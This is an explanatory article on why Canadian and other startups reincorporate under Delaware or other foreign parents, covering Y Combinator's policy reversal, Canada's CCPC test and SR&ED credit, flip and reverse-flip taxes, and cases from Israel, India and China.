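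On 5 February 2026, Y Combinator (2026) announced that it would accept Canadian corporations again. Tan wrote that the accelerator had dropped Canada after noticing that its "top-performing Canadian companies reincorporated in the US", probably because this made it easier to raise money at Demo Day. He said Y Combinator did not want to suggest that it no longer funded Canadian startups. In *Y Combinator to resume investing in Canadian-incorporated startups* (Hemmadi and McIntyre, 2026), Michael Buhr of C100 said the exclusion would have had little effect on Canada's startups overall because so few join the programme.

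The reversal may not have changed much for companies that do join Y Combinator. Cole Dermott, who completed the programme in the autumn of 2025, told BetaKit that founders are "guided" towards a Delaware corporation. The community group TechTO surveyed 52 Canadian founders who had been through Y Combinator and found that 75% had created a US entity at some point. TechTO did not report how many had flipped, so some of those entities may have been ordinary subsidiaries.

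### Did reincorporating double valuations?

Tan defended the original decision by saying that, over Y Combinator's 20 years, Canadian companies that reincorporated in the United States had reached twice the average valuation of those that did not. He also said that every Canadian company from the program worth US$1 billion or close to it was a Delaware company.

Even if both statements are accurate, they do not show that a flip makes a company more valuable. Strong companies attract American investors, who may then ask for a Delaware parent. Suppose a strong company is worth US$50 million and a weak one US$10 million, and that where a company incorporates has no effect on its value. If 13 of 20 companies that flip are strong, but only four of 20 that stay Canadian are, the companies that flip will be worth an average of US$36 million, twice the US$18 million average of those that stay.

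Timing distorts the comparison as well. A company that fails after six months has had little time to flip, so it will probably count as one that stayed Canadian, while a company that flips in its third year has already survived that long. Flips also cost money, which a struggling company is less likely to spend.

One or two exceptional companies could produce the whole difference. Suppose 50 companies stay Canadian and 50 flip, and every company is worth US$20 million except one that flipped, which is worth US$1.02 billion. The average for the companies that flipped will be twice as high. Comparing medians would avoid this problem but not the others.

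The effect of incorporating in the United States is also hard to separate from the effect of being located there. Tan has claimed that companies that stay in San Francisco after Demo Day are two and a half times as likely to reach a US$1 billion valuation. If companies that flip are also more likely to move to San Francisco, some of their advantage may come from being near customers and investors. Bayne believes any real benefit comes from being physically in a place like Silicon Valley, not from having a US company on paper.

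Ruffolo dismissed Tan's figures as fuzzy data, according to BetaKit's *Y Combinator reverses decision, will invest in Canadian-domiciled startups again*. A fair test would compare companies that had similar founders, products and revenue before some of them reincorporated, as studies that correct for selection try to do. In February, Tan described the companies that reincorporated as top performers but didn't say whether they were already performing well before the move, which makes it harder to tell whether reincorporating helped them.

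### Is Canadian incorporation a barrier?

Many lawyers and investors say that a Canadian company can raise American money without a flip. Vancouver investor Chris Neumann told BetaKit that he had found nearly all American venture firms willing to back companies incorporated in Canada. Perey and colleagues note that American venture capitalists invested directly in nine of the ten largest Canadian venture financings of 2018.

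*Stress-testing the U.S. Flip* (2026), an article the Canadian law firm Fasken published after the Y Combinator episode, argues that most founders are better off with a Canadian company. A US parent with a Canadian business has to follow both countries' legal and tax rules, so it pays advisers in both, and it gives up valuable Canadian tax benefits.

The large Canadian deals are limited evidence that US investors will back companies incorporated in Canada, because a count of Canadian financings may include companies that had already moved under a Delaware parent. Cohere is a clearer example because it is incorporated in Canada and Nvidia still joined its latest round.

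But Nvidia is a corporation, so it could not have claimed the QSBS exemption, and the cost of a few extra tax forms is trivial in a C$7 billion round. Cohere's success in raising money is therefore weak evidence of whether an American with US$50,000 to invest will choose a Canadian startup over a similar one in Delaware.

Where a company incorporates probably matters most in the first rounds, and mainly for companies that depend on individual American investors. A Toronto founder who hopes to raise US$1 million from 20 angels at Demo Day has a strong reason to start with a Delaware parent. A founder who expects the same amount from a single US fund whose main limited partners are pension funds could reasonably ask whether the fund needs a Delaware company.

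## Canadian tax rules that reward staying Canadian

A Toronto startup that puts itself under a Delaware parent gives up a Canadian research credit worth up to C$2.1 million a year in cash. Among private companies, only a Canadian-controlled private corporation (CCPC) can get the credit at its full rate. CCPC status also gives founders and employees tax relief on their shares. A company can lose that status without leaving Canada if it sells too many shares to foreign investors.

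### The test for a CCPC

The Government of Canada's *Type of corporation* lists the conditions. The company must be resident in Canada and, with an exception for some very old companies, incorporated there. A Delaware parent therefore does not qualify. Its Canadian subsidiary does not qualify either, even if all the parent's shareholders live in Toronto, because a foreign company controls it.

The business must also not be controlled by non-residents, public companies, Canadian companies listed on a foreign exchange, or any combination of them. Control can be legal, which means owning enough votes to elect most of the directors, or factual, which means having enough influence to run the company without those votes. A US investor with 40% of the votes and a veto over every important decision might have factual control.

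A company that meets all the earlier conditions can still fail the last one, even if its foreign shareholders have no connection to each other. The tax authorities add up all the shares that non-residents and public companies own, and ask whether one person who owned them all would have legal control, which means more than 50% of the votes. Counter Tax's *Canadian Controlled Private Corporation status* calls this person the "hypothetical shareholder". Canadians do not need a majority, so a company split exactly in half can still qualify, according to the Government of Canada's archived tax bulletin *Canadian-Controlled Private Corporation*.

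What matters here is residence rather than citizenship. If one of Harbord's founders moves to California and stops being a Canadian resident, that founder's shares count towards the foreign total, even though nobody has bought or sold any. Shares that a Canadian public company such as Shopify buys also count towards that total.

### A share register through two US investments

Suppose an AI company in Montreal has 7.2 million voting shares. US funds hold 35% of them, and the founders and other Canadian residents hold the rest. A new US investor buys 1.8 million newly issued shares, which is 20% of the enlarged company. A year later, another US investor buys 1 million newly issued shares, which is 10% of the company after that sale.

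| Voting shares (millions) | At the start | After the first new investor | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian residents | 4.68 (65%) | 4.68 (52%) | 4.68 (46.8%) |
| Original US funds | 2.52 (35%) | 2.52 (28%) | 2.52 (25.2%) |
| First new US investor | – | 1.80 (20%) | 1.80 (18%) |
| Second new US investor | – | – | 1.00 (10%) |
| Total | 7.20 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Foreign share | 35% | 48% | 53.2% |
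| CCPC | Yes | Yes | No |

The first sale adds only 13 percentage points to the foreign share because it also dilutes the original US funds. The second adds 5.2 points, enough to end the company's status. If Canadian residents had bought at least 320,000 of the last million shares, the foreign share would have stayed at or below 50%.

According to the Canadian law firm BLG, rights to acquire shares also count, even if they depend on a future event. Suppose the first new investor also receives a warrant, which is a right to buy 400,000 more shares at a fixed price. The tax authorities would treat the investor as already owning those shares. Foreign investors would then have 4.72 million of 9.4 million shares, or 50.2%, and the company would lose its status when it signed the warrant. A SAFE could have a similar effect because it gives its holder a right to future shares.

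An agreement among shareholders can also help a company keep its CCPC status. In a 2012 case summarised by thor.ca, the tax agency had refused to pay Bioartificial Gel Technologies' research credits, but the Tax Court of Canada found that the company was a CCPC even though non-residents together held most of its voting shares. An agreement among all the shareholders limited how many directors the non-residents could choose, so even a single owner of all the non-residents' shares could not have elected a majority of the board. Relying on such an agreement is risky for a startup, which may run out of money before a court decides the case.

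### The research credit

Canada's scientific research and experimental development (SR&ED) tax credit gives companies back part of what they spend on research in the country. A Canadian-controlled private corporation (CCPC) gets 35% of its qualifying spending up to a yearly limit, and receives any credit beyond the tax it owes in cash. Other companies generally get 15%, which they can only use to reduce their tax.

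Parliament made the credit more generous in March 2026, when it passed the measures that KPMG's *Canada Enacts 2025 Budget Measures* (2026) describes.

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending that can earn 35% | C$3 million | C$6 million |
| Taxable capital at which the limit starts to fall | C$10 million | C$15 million |
| Taxable capital at which the limit reaches zero | C$50 million | C$75 million |
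| Research equipment | Excluded | Included |
| Companies eligible for the 35% rate | CCPCs | CCPCs and some Canadian public companies |

The government first planned a limit of C$4.5 million, then raised it to C$6 million in its 2025 budget (Parliamentary Budget Officer, *Enhancing the Scientific Research and Experimental Development Tax Incentives*, 2026). The new limit applies to tax years that begin after 15 December 2024 (PwC, *SR&ED updates*, 2025). The rules may soon change again, as Kervin's *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026* (2026) lists changes to the credit among the main measures for technology companies in the November 2026 budget.

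Taxable capital is roughly the money a company has raised from shareholders and lenders, less its accumulated losses. Harbord had raised C$58.4 million by the end of its Series B. If losses had reduced its taxable capital to C$45 million, halfway between the two thresholds, its spending limit for the next year would be C$3 million.

A CCPC can now choose to have its limit based on revenue instead (BDO, *SR&ED tax credit program significantly enhanced as Bill C-15 passes*, 2026). The thresholds are again C$15 million and C$75 million, but they apply to average revenue over the previous three years. Harbord would keep the full C$6 million limit if its revenue had averaged less than C$15 million. This option is especially useful to AI companies, which often raise large sums long before they have many customers.

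### What C$3 million of wages is worth

Suppose an AI company pays C$3 million in a year to engineers who work in Canada on qualifying research. As well as those wages, it can claim a standard overhead allowance of 55% of qualifying wages, instead of working out how much of its rent and electricity went into research. In an example from Perey and colleagues, C$100 of spending counts as C$155.

| | CCPC | Not a CCPC |
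|---|---|---|
| Qualifying wages | C$3,000,000 | C$3,000,000 |
| Overhead allowance | C$1,650,000 | C$1,650,000 |
| Spending that counts | C$4,650,000 | C$4,650,000 |
| Rate | 35% | 15% |
| Credit | C$1,627,500 | C$697,500 |
| Cash that year if the company owes no tax | C$1,627,500 | None |

These figures exclude provincial credits and are based on the CCPC having the full C$6 million limit. Without the overhead allowance, the credit would be C$1.05 million for the CCPC and C$450,000 for the other company.

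The company without the status can save its C$697,500 credit for up to 20 years and use it when it becomes profitable. The permanent difference is C$930,000 a year if the company eventually owes enough tax to use the credit, and the full C$1.63 million if it never does. A startup with eighteen months of cash left gets very little value from a credit that it may use in ten years.

### Which AI costs count

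The work has to aim at a technological advance, through research or experimental development of a new or better product. Developing a more reliable way to train a model may qualify, but connecting an existing model to a customer's billing system probably doesn't, because the method is already known. Wages for sales staff never count, and companies can claim only 80% of most payments to outside contractors.

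Companies can again claim the research tax credit on equipment, including chips for training models, if they bought it on or after 16 December 2024. Before Canada removed equipment from the credit in 2014, small companies could get only 40% of their credit for equipment in cash. If the same rule applies now, a small company that buys chips for C$1 million would get a credit of C$350,000, of which C$140,000 would be cash.

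Rented computing is harder to classify. Many AI startups rent time on a cloud provider's machines, and the cost may count as a lease of equipment, a service or an overhead, depending on the contract and how the company uses the machines. If it is an overhead, a company that takes the 55% allowance can't claim it separately. The company could give up the allowance and claim its actual overheads instead, but the company in the example above would gain only if its qualifying overheads exceeded C$1.65 million. Computing that serves paying customers is not research, whoever owns the machines. If the rented machines are in a foreign data centre, it may also be unclear whether the work took place in Canada.

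### Founders' capital gains

Canada normally taxes half of a capital gain. The lifetime capital gains exemption lets a Canadian resident pay no tax on up to C$1.25 million of gains from shares in a qualifying CCPC. Fasken estimates that this saves up to about C$335,000 in tax, depending on the province.

The company must still be a CCPC on the day of the sale and have been one for the previous 24 months. The seller, or someone related to the seller, must have owned the shares throughout that period. At the time of the sale, at least 90% of the company's assets by value must be in use in an active business carried on mainly in Canada. For the two years before the sale, the minimum is half. A big funding round can make the 90% condition harder to meet. Harbord was worth C$200 million just after its Series B, including C$40 million of new cash. If the tax agency decided that the business did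 not need that cash, only about 80% of its assets would qualify.

Founders of the Montreal company would lose access to the exemption when foreign ownership reached 53.2%. They might be able to use it earlier, for example by transferring their shares to a holding company at a gain while the business was still a CCPC.

The exemption covers a larger share of the gain in smaller sales. A founder who makes C$2.5 million from a sale pays no tax on half of it. Harbord's two founders each make about C$80 million, so the exemption would cover less than 2% of each founder's gain.

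Two other benefits of CCPC status also matter less to most venture-backed companies. A CCPC pays a lower tax rate on its first C$500,000 of business income, but a company losing money has no such income. Investors who sell shares in one eligible small business can defer the tax if they reinvest in another, which helps angel investors more than the company.

### Employees' stock options

An engineer at Harbord has options to buy 20,000 shares at C$1 each and exercises them when the shares are worth C$8 each. The engineer pays C$20,000 for shares worth C$160,000, a benefit of C$140,000, but can't yet sell them to raise cash.

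If Harbord was a CCPC when it granted the options, the engineer owes no tax until selling the shares. Otherwise, the tax is due for the year the engineer exercises the options. If the engineer's tax rate is 50% and half the benefit is exempt, the engineer would owe C$35,000 on shares that might later become worthless.

An employee of a CCPC can also get the 50% deduction on options with an exercise price below the shares' market value on the day of the grant, provided they hold the shares for two years. At another company, a price below market value rules out the deduction, and the engineer's tax bill would double to C$70,000. A startup with CCPC status can therefore give early staff a better deal without paying them more cash.

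The deferral carries a risk because the taxable benefit stays at C$140,000 even if the shares are worth much less when the engineer sells them.

### The capital gains dispute

In its April 2024 budget, the Canadian government proposed taxing two-thirds of capital gains instead of half. The higher fraction would have applied to all gains of companies and trusts, and to individuals' gains above C$250,000 a year. To soften the effect on founders, the government also proposed the Canadian Entrepreneurs' Incentive. Under it, qualifying founders would eventually have paid tax on only a third of their gains, up to a lifetime limit of C$2 million in gains.

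Many technology founders and investors said the increase would drive entrepreneurs out of the country. The government cancelled it in March 2025, before Parliament had passed it. Stern Cohen's *2025 federal budget commentary* reports that the budget that November also dropped the incentive but kept the C$1.25 million exemption. Some tax advisers were glad to see the incentive go. Mondaq's *Buckle up Canada the government is maxing out the country's credit card* called it "such a ridiculous proposal".

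Together, the two proposals would have helped some founders. The table compares them with the law after the cancellation. The founder in the table pays tax at about 53.5%, the top rate in Ontario, and can use the C$1.25 million exemption in both cases and the full incentive under the proposals.

| Founder's gain | Taxable amount after the cancellation | Taxable amount under both proposals | Extra tax under both proposals |
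|---|---|---|---|
| C$4 million | C$1.4 million | C$1.1 million | –C$0.13 million |
| C$5.5 million | C$2.1 million | C$2.1 million | None |
| C$10 million | C$4.4 million | C$5.1 million | C$0.40 million |
| C$80 million | C$39.4 million | C$51.8 million | C$6.6 million |

Founders with gains above C$5.5 million benefited when both the planned tax increase and the planned tax cut were cancelled, while those with smaller gains missed out on the cut. Most angel investors would have faced the increase without getting the cut, so they had good reason to oppose the increase.

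In October 2026 several industry groups campaigned for a Canadian counterpart to the US QSBS exemption (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canadian tech and investor groups call for tax incentives, capital gains rollover*). The budget of 5 November 2026 revived the idea of a special relief in a larger form, the Canada Growth Incentive, which would exempt up to C$15 million of gains. McLauchlan's *Canada to implement QSBS-style tax incentive and 'level playing field' with US* (2026) gives the example of a founder with a C$15 million gain, who would keep nearly 96% of it instead of 71%, a difference of about C$3.75 million.

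The company would have to be a CCPC and have no more than C$100 million in assets immediately before and after it issued the shares. It would also have to do business mainly in Canada for at least two years afterwards. But by the time of the sale, it could be any private company resident in Canada, or one listed on a Canadian exchange. Founders of the Montreal company who lost the C$1.25 million exemption because of their US investors might still qualify for the much larger one. They would not qualify if they moved the company under a Delaware parent and sold shares in that parent.

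The same budget would, in some cases, give people who sell shares in one Canadian small business up to five years to reinvest in another. They now have until the end of the next calendar year. The government estimates that both measures together would cost C$715 million over five years (McIntyre, 2026, *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*).

### Does the control test penalise growth?

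BLG argues that Canadian technology companies can face both a shortage of domestic capital and tax rules that "penalize them for relying on foreign investors". Companies that have grown enough to need large rounds are the most likely to cross the 50% line, and foreign investors supply most of the money in large Canadian rounds.

The sudden loss of the credit at 50% gives companies a reason to favour Canadian investors even when they pay less. Suppose the Montreal company has the C$3 million of research wages in the earlier example and is selling its last million shares at C$10 each. It could offer 320,000 of those shares to Canadian investors at half price, raise C$1.6 million less, and get the difference back through one year's credit. Companies should not have to choose investors this way, especially if American investors would do more to help them find customers.

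Some companies have tried to get around the rule by splitting into two companies. Perey and colleagues describe one version, in which a US company runs the business while a separate CCPC does the research in Canada. BLG says that pairs of sister companies with the same shareholders have generally proved expensive and unwieldy, and that most startups either keep foreign investment within the limit or give up CCPC status.

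The best argument for favouring Canadian ownership is later tax revenue. Foreign investors generally pay no Canadian tax on gains from shares in technology companies, while Canadian investors usually do. BLG makes this point to argue for drawing more Canadian money into startups. If the San Francisco fund's C$60 million profit on Harbord had gone to Canadian individuals at the top Ontario rate, they would have owed about C$16 million in tax. The argument is weaker for Canadian pension funds, which pay no tax on their investment gains, although pensioners pay tax on their pensions.

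The control test also keeps the cash credit away from subsidiaries of large foreign companies. Google does not need C$2.1 million from Canadian taxpayers to pay for a research laboratory in Toronto. But a startup with several unrelated US investors, none of whom controls it, may have no profits, no rich parent and most of its staff in Canada. The test would separate these cases better if it excluded only companies controlled by one foreign investor or by a group of them acting together.

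If the credit is meant to increase research in Canada, the owners' residence should matter little, since engineers in Montreal learn the same things and pay the same income tax whoever owns the shares. Even if it is meant to enrich Canadian shareholders, a sudden cutoff is hard to justify. A company that is 48% foreign-owned gets cash, though nearly half of the credit's value belongs to foreign shareholders, while one that is 53.2% foreign-owned gets no cash. A credit that shrank gradually as foreign ownership rose would fit this second aim better, but it would be harder to administer and would give foreign investors a reason to bargain over each percentage point.

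Perey and colleagues observe that US investors who know about the credit may expect a startup to keep its CCPC status for as long as possible, because the cash reduces the amount the investors have to put in. The credit is too small to affect the largest AI companies' choice of investors. Its maximum of C$2.1 million is 0.03% of the C$7 billion Cohere hopes to raise in its Series E. The limit on foreign ownership matters most to a company with a few dozen engineers and no profits, because the credit may pay a third or more of its research wages.

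## Moving the parent company to another country, and back

Moving the parent company to another country, called a flip, costs little while the company is worth almost nothing. If the company flips after it has become valuable, its Canadian shareholders can owe millions of dollars in tax on shares they have not sold, and reversing the flip later can also trigger US tax. Companies from Israel, India and China also use foreign parents. Many Israeli founders set one up from the start, several large Indian companies have paid large sums to move their parent companies back to India, and the Chinese government forced Meta to give up an AI company that had moved to Singapore.

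### The steps of a Canadian flip

Suppose Harbord, the hypothetical Toronto company, flips just before its Series B. Its lawyers form Harbord Inc., a Delaware corporation with the same classes of shares as the Canadian company. The shareholders transfer their shares in the Canadian company to Harbord Inc. and receive the same number of Harbord Inc. shares. A founder with 4 million common shares in the old company now has 4 million in the new parent, and everyone's percentage stays the same. Employees exchange their options for options on the parent's shares. If a shareholder refuses, the others may have to rely on a drag-along clause or ask a court to approve the exchange.

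The old shareholder agreement now covers a company with a single shareholder, so the founders and investors sign new agreements with Harbord Inc. on board seats, pro-rata rights and a future sale. The parent and its Canadian subsidiary also need a contract that sets out who owns the software and who pays for the engineers' work. Leaving the software in the subsidiary is simplest, because Canada can tax a transfer to the parent as a sale at market value. The San Francisco fund then buys its Series B shares from Harbord Inc.

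BLG calls this reorganisation a "somersault" and cites Starton Therapeutics, a British Columbia company that became a subsidiary of a new Delaware corporation in November 2025. After a somersault, the Canadian company is no longer a Canadian-controlled private corporation (CCPC). Some provincial help also depends on Canadian incorporation. Fasken notes that investors who buy new shares in a qualifying British Columbia company can get a provincial tax credit worth 30% of their investment.

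### Tax on a gain nobody has received

Canadian shareholders can usually postpone tax when they exchange their shares for shares in another Canadian company, but not for shares in a foreign one, so Canada taxes that exchange as a sale. Harbord's founders paid almost nothing for their shares, so nearly all of the shares' value is a gain.

| Time of the flip | Value of a share | Each founder's gain | Tax each founder owes |
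|---|---|---|---|
| At founding | Almost nothing | None | None |
| Seed round | C$1.20 | C$4.8 million | C$0.95 million |
| Series A | C$3 | C$12 million | C$2.9 million |
| Series B | C$8 | C$32 million | C$8.2 million |

The table assumes that each founder pays the top Ontario tax rate and can use the full C$1.25 million capital gains exemption. It also values common shares at the price investors paid for preferred shares. Preferred shares are often worth more, so the actual tax bills could be lower.

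The exemption covers about a quarter of the gain at the seed round but only 4% at Series B. Neither founder has received any cash, and few people will buy a minority stake in a private company. If Harbord later fails, a founder may not get the tax back, because Canada lets people carry capital losses back only three years.

Foreign investors and Canadian pension funds generally owe no Canadian tax on such gains, so when an American investor asks for a flip, the founders, employees and angel investors owe most of the tax.

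### How exchangeable shares postpone the tax

Harbord's lawyers could avoid the immediate tax by adding a second Canadian company, owned by the Delaware parent. The Canadian shareholders would transfer their Harbord shares to this company and receive "exchangeable shares" in it, while foreign shareholders would receive ordinary shares in the parent. The Canadian shareholders can postpone the tax because their new shares come from a Canadian company.

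Perey and colleagues explain that the exchangeable shares copy the rights of the parent's shares as closely as possible. If the parent pays a dividend of C$0.10 a share, the Canadian company pays the same amount on each exchangeable share. Holders can ask to swap their exchangeable shares for the parent's shares at any time, and normally owe the postponed tax when they swap.

For a founder who flips at Series B, this postpones about C$8.2 million in tax. If Harbord later sells for C$20 a share, the founder owes tax on the larger gain but has C$80 million in cash to pay it. If the shares become worthless, the founder never owes the tax. When they flip, founders can usually choose to realise just enough of their gain to use the C$1.25 million exemption, which they would otherwise lose when CCPC status ends.

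The structure requires another company, more contracts and ongoing legal work. Perey and colleagues warn that shareholders, and sometimes even their lawyers, do not understand it well, which causes confusion when someone tries to sell. The structure makes most sense for founders with large gains. A founder whose shares are worth C$200,000 could exchange them and use the exemption instead.

### Other ways to have a US company

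Instead of adding a parent, a Canadian company can move itself to Delaware law through a procedure called continuance. It remains the same company, with the same shareholders and contracts, but the Canada-US tax treaty then makes it a US resident. BLG says that the move does not count as a sale by the shareholders. Canada instead taxes the company in two ways.

The first tax applies as if the company had sold everything it owns at market value. Just after its Series B, Harbord is worth C$200 million, including C$40 million of new cash. If the other C$160 million is software and goodwill that cost almost nothing for tax purposes, and half of the gain is taxable at 26.5%, the company owes C$21.2 million. Past losses can reduce this bill.

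Losses cannot reduce the departure tax, which applies to the value of the company's assets minus its debts and the capital its shareholders paid in. Harbord has no debts and C$58.4 million of paid-in capital, so it would be taxed on C$141.6 million. Perey and colleagues report a rate of 25%, but BLG explains that the treaty lowers it to 5% for a move to the United States, so Harbord would owe about C$7.1 million. If Harbord had no past losses, the two taxes together would equal 71% of the cash it had just raised. After the move, its Toronto office would still pay Canadian tax as a branch of a foreign company.

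Founders can also split the business between sister companies, a US one that sells the product and a CCPC that does the research. This works best from the start, because moving valuable software between the companies later could be taxable. Every new investor has to buy shares in both, and the founders have to decide how to divide the money and the software between the two companies.

Setting up a US subsidiary under a Canadian parent is much simpler than moving the parent. The subsidiary can hire Americans and sign contracts with American customers, and shareholders keep their existing shares. But it does little for an investor who wants shares in a US corporation. Perey and colleagues also point out that some US research grants are open only to companies incorporated in the United States.

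| | Who owes Canadian tax on the change | Can the Canadian company stay a CCPC? | What new investors buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Canadian shareholders, unless they use exchangeable shares | No | Shares in a US corporation |
| Continuance | The company | No | Shares in a US corporation |
| Sister companies from the start | Nobody | Yes | Shares in both companies |
| US subsidiary | Nobody | Yes | Shares in a Canadian corporation |

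### Why a return is harder

If Harbord Inc. later moves to Ontario law, the United States may keep taxing it as an American company. Congress wrote "anti-inversion" rules to stop US companies from escaping tax by changing their legal home. A company is exempt if it has substantial business activities in the new country, which means that enough of its income, assets and employees are there. Harbord's engineers are in Toronto, but it could still fail this test if nearly all its customers are American. Both countries would then tax it as a domestic company.

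Passing the test can be expensive too. Perey and colleagues explain that the company is likely to owe 21% US tax on the increase in its assets' value, and that US shareholders generally owe tax on their own gains. By then the company may have many more American shareholders than when it left, and they would have to approve the move despite the tax they would owe.

### Why many Israeli startups begin in Delaware

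In Israel, local incorporation has declined mainly because new companies are registering abroad. Calcalist's *Half of Israel’s new startups now incorporate in the US* reports that the share of new startups registering in Israel fell from 74% in 2022 to 65% in 2023 and 50% in 2024, then rose to 52% in 2025, according to data from the law firm Meitar and the valuation firm S Cube. An industry survey reported in Cyprus Mail's *Startups leaving Israel to incorporate abroad amid easier US rules* (2025) found a similar result for 2025, with 45% of about 460 startups incorporating abroad.

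The decline began in early 2023 with the government's plan to overhaul the courts, and continued during the war that started that October. Globes' *Israel Innovation Authority* reports an official 2023 estimate that 50% to 80% of startups were incorporating overseas, well above the 35% in Meitar's data for that year.

Dudi Fruchtman, the Meitar partner who led the research, told Calcalist that two or three founders living in Israel would still usually pay less tax with an Israeli parent and a US subsidiary, so tax does not explain the change. He said investors had only rarely insisted on a US company, and blamed the change on a "herd effect driven by fear". Founders may choose Delaware just because another founder tells them it makes fundraising easier, since the choice costs almost nothing in the first year. Existing companies talked about leaving in 2023, but few did, because of the cost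 and paperwork. Cybersecurity companies have a more specific reason to choose Delaware, because American investors dominate their industry.

### What Israel collects when technology leaves

A startup with a Delaware parent can still keep its intellectual property, such as software and patents, in an Israeli subsidiary. If a foreign buyer acquires an Israeli company and then moves its intellectual property abroad, Israel can tax the sale of the shares, the transfer and sometimes a deemed dividend. According to The Jerusalem Post (2025), the combined tax can exceed 80%.

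In November 2025 the Israel Tax Authority offered large foreign buyers a more predictable arrangement. The buyer's group must have more than 10 billion shekels (about US$3.2 billion) in yearly revenue, transfer all the intellectual property within 180 days, and keep a research centre in Israel until the end of the seventh tax year after the purchase. The tax on the gain from the transfer can then be only 6%. Meitar's *Significant Changes in the Taxation of the Israeli High-Tech Sector* (2025) explains that the authority will accept a valuation of the intellectual property that is at least 85% of the purchase price, adjusted for items such as cash and debts. Companies that think this is too high can argue for a lower figure.

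Israel's finance ministry expects about 10 billion shekels in tax from Google's US$32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company with a US parent. Almost all of it would come from the founders and Israeli employees. Calcalist claims that Israel could have collected tens of billions of shekels more if Wiz had been an Israeli company, but that seems too high under the new arrangement. A 6% tax on 85% of the price would bring in about US$1.6 billion, or 5 billion shekels. Even the standard corporate rate of 23% would bring in only about 20 billion.

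Companies that accepted Israeli government research grants face a separate charge if they transfer the technology those grants helped pay for abroad. The Israel Innovation Authority, which awards the grants, must approve the transfer. A company that received US$1 million must repay at least that amount plus interest, minus the royalties it has already paid. The formula also depends on the sale price and research spending, but the total is capped at US$6 million plus interest, or US$3 million plus interest if the buyer promises to keep the research jobs in Israel for at least three years. Companies usually pay much less than the cap, and the median payment from 2005 to 2024 was less than 1.5 times the grant.

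Israel has since added an incentive to do research there. EY (2026) describes a law that gives qualifying companies a research tax credit, with any unused part payable in cash after four years. The rate is 25% to 30% for certain companies in favoured regions but only 3% to 4% for ordinary research companies. A founder in Tel Aviv therefore gets much less from it than a Toronto founder gets from Canada's 35% credit.

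### Why Indian companies left, and why they return

Many Indian founders set up a parent company in Singapore or Delaware to raise foreign money and perhaps list abroad. *War slows IPOs, but startups keep bringing headquarters home* (Saha, 2026) counts nearly 20 technology startups that have moved their parent back to India, are doing so or are considering it. Thirteen of them had finished or begun the move by March 2026.

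Companies that move their parent back to India mostly want to list on an Indian exchange, where investors know their products and pay high prices for shares. Indian e-commerce companies trade at 136 times their yearly profits on average, compared with 26 times for US ones. For financial technology companies, the figures are 363 and 11. These ratios exaggerate the advantage, because tiny profits produce a very high ratio even when the share price is modest. But Prashant Singhal, a partner at the accounting firm EY, told Saha that a company worth less than US$50 billion gets little attention on US markets. B.L. Bajaj, who runs an investment banking firm, said investors in India follow mid-sized companies more closely.

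Returning to India has also become quicker. Since 2024 a foreign parent has been able to merge into its Indian subsidiary through a fast-track process instead of waiting for a tribunal. The reorganisation now typically takes three to six months.

The tax can still be very large. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, explained in Abrar's *PhonePe investors had to pay Rs 8,000 cr taxes* that moving to India counts as a sale by the existing investors, who pay tax on the increase in value. Khaitan & Co's *Reverse Flipping* (2024) puts the tax on PhonePe's move at about US$1 billion. The Groww figure comes from Outlook Money's *Groww IPO* (2025), and the Razorpay figure from Inc42's *Razorpay’s Taxing Flip, New-Age Tech Stocks Fumble & More*. Entrepreneur India reported the Meesho figure before the company paid.

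| | Business | Former parent | Return | Tax (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | Payments | Singapore | 2022 | About 1 billion |
| Groww | Investing | Delaware | 2024 | 159 million |
| Razorpay | Payments | United States | 2025 | About 350 million |
| Meesho | Online shopping | Delaware | 2025 | 288 million (expected) |

None of the four is mainly an AI company, but an AI company with a valuable foreign parent would face the same rules. Razorpay owed only about US$146 million of its tax to India. The rest presumably went to the United States, which taxes companies on their gains when they leave.

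Nigam said PhonePe could afford the move because investors such as Walmart and Tencent were willing to wait decades for a return. A venture fund near the end of its ten-year term would find it harder to pay tax now for a listing that might come later. Inc42's *Meesho Files Updated DRHP, To Raise INR 4,250 Cr Via Fresh Issue* reports that Meesho's loss rose almost twelvefold in the year to March 2025, to about US$458 million, mainly because of one-off costs that included tax on its own move.

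Companies can pay for the move and still wait years to list. PhonePe paused its listing because of weak markets and was preparing to restart it in late 2026, according to Business Standard's *PhonePe prepares to restart IPO process amid improving market conditions* (2026). Razorpay filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Business Today's *Fintech Unicorn Razorpay files confidential DRHP to launch its IPO; check details* (2026). In November, Flipkart, an online retailer that has also moved its parent back, still had no firm plans to list, according to Business Today's *Flipkart leadership shake up* (2026).

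A parliamentary committee has proposed letting foreign companies transfer their registration directly to India's international financial centre, a special zone with its own rules. They would keep their contracts and legal identity. In *Why the parliamentary panel's proposal on reverse flip should be extended*, Agarwal and Sharma (2026) argue that the option should cover the whole country, because moving by merger still attracts high stamp duty and is exempt from capital gains tax only under certain conditions. Both work at Khaitan & Co, a law firm that advises on such moves.

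### Chinese companies with Cayman and Singapore parents

Chinese technology companies have long had parent companies in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman company sells shares to foreign investors and owns a subsidiary in China, often through another company in Hong Kong. China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so the subsidiary may control the operating business through contracts instead of owning its shares. The Cayman company can list in Hong Kong or New York, and investors can trade its shares without directly owning a restricted Chinese business. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that listed in Hong Kong in 2021, has a Cayman parent.

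Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, and have required them to report others. The rules can cover a company whose headquarters, main place of business or majority owners are Chinese, even if its parent is incorporated elsewhere, such as in the Cayman Islands. An AI company in China that wants American money therefore has a reason to move its managers and staff out of the country as well as its parent.

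### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents for tasks such as research and data analysis, moved its operations as well as its parent company. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In May 2025 the US venture firm Benchmark led a US$75 million round. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that reincorporating there let Butterfly Effect avoid the US investment restrictions.

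Meta bought Manus for more than US$2 billion on 29 December 2025. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the purchase in January. On 27 April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel it on national security grounds. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

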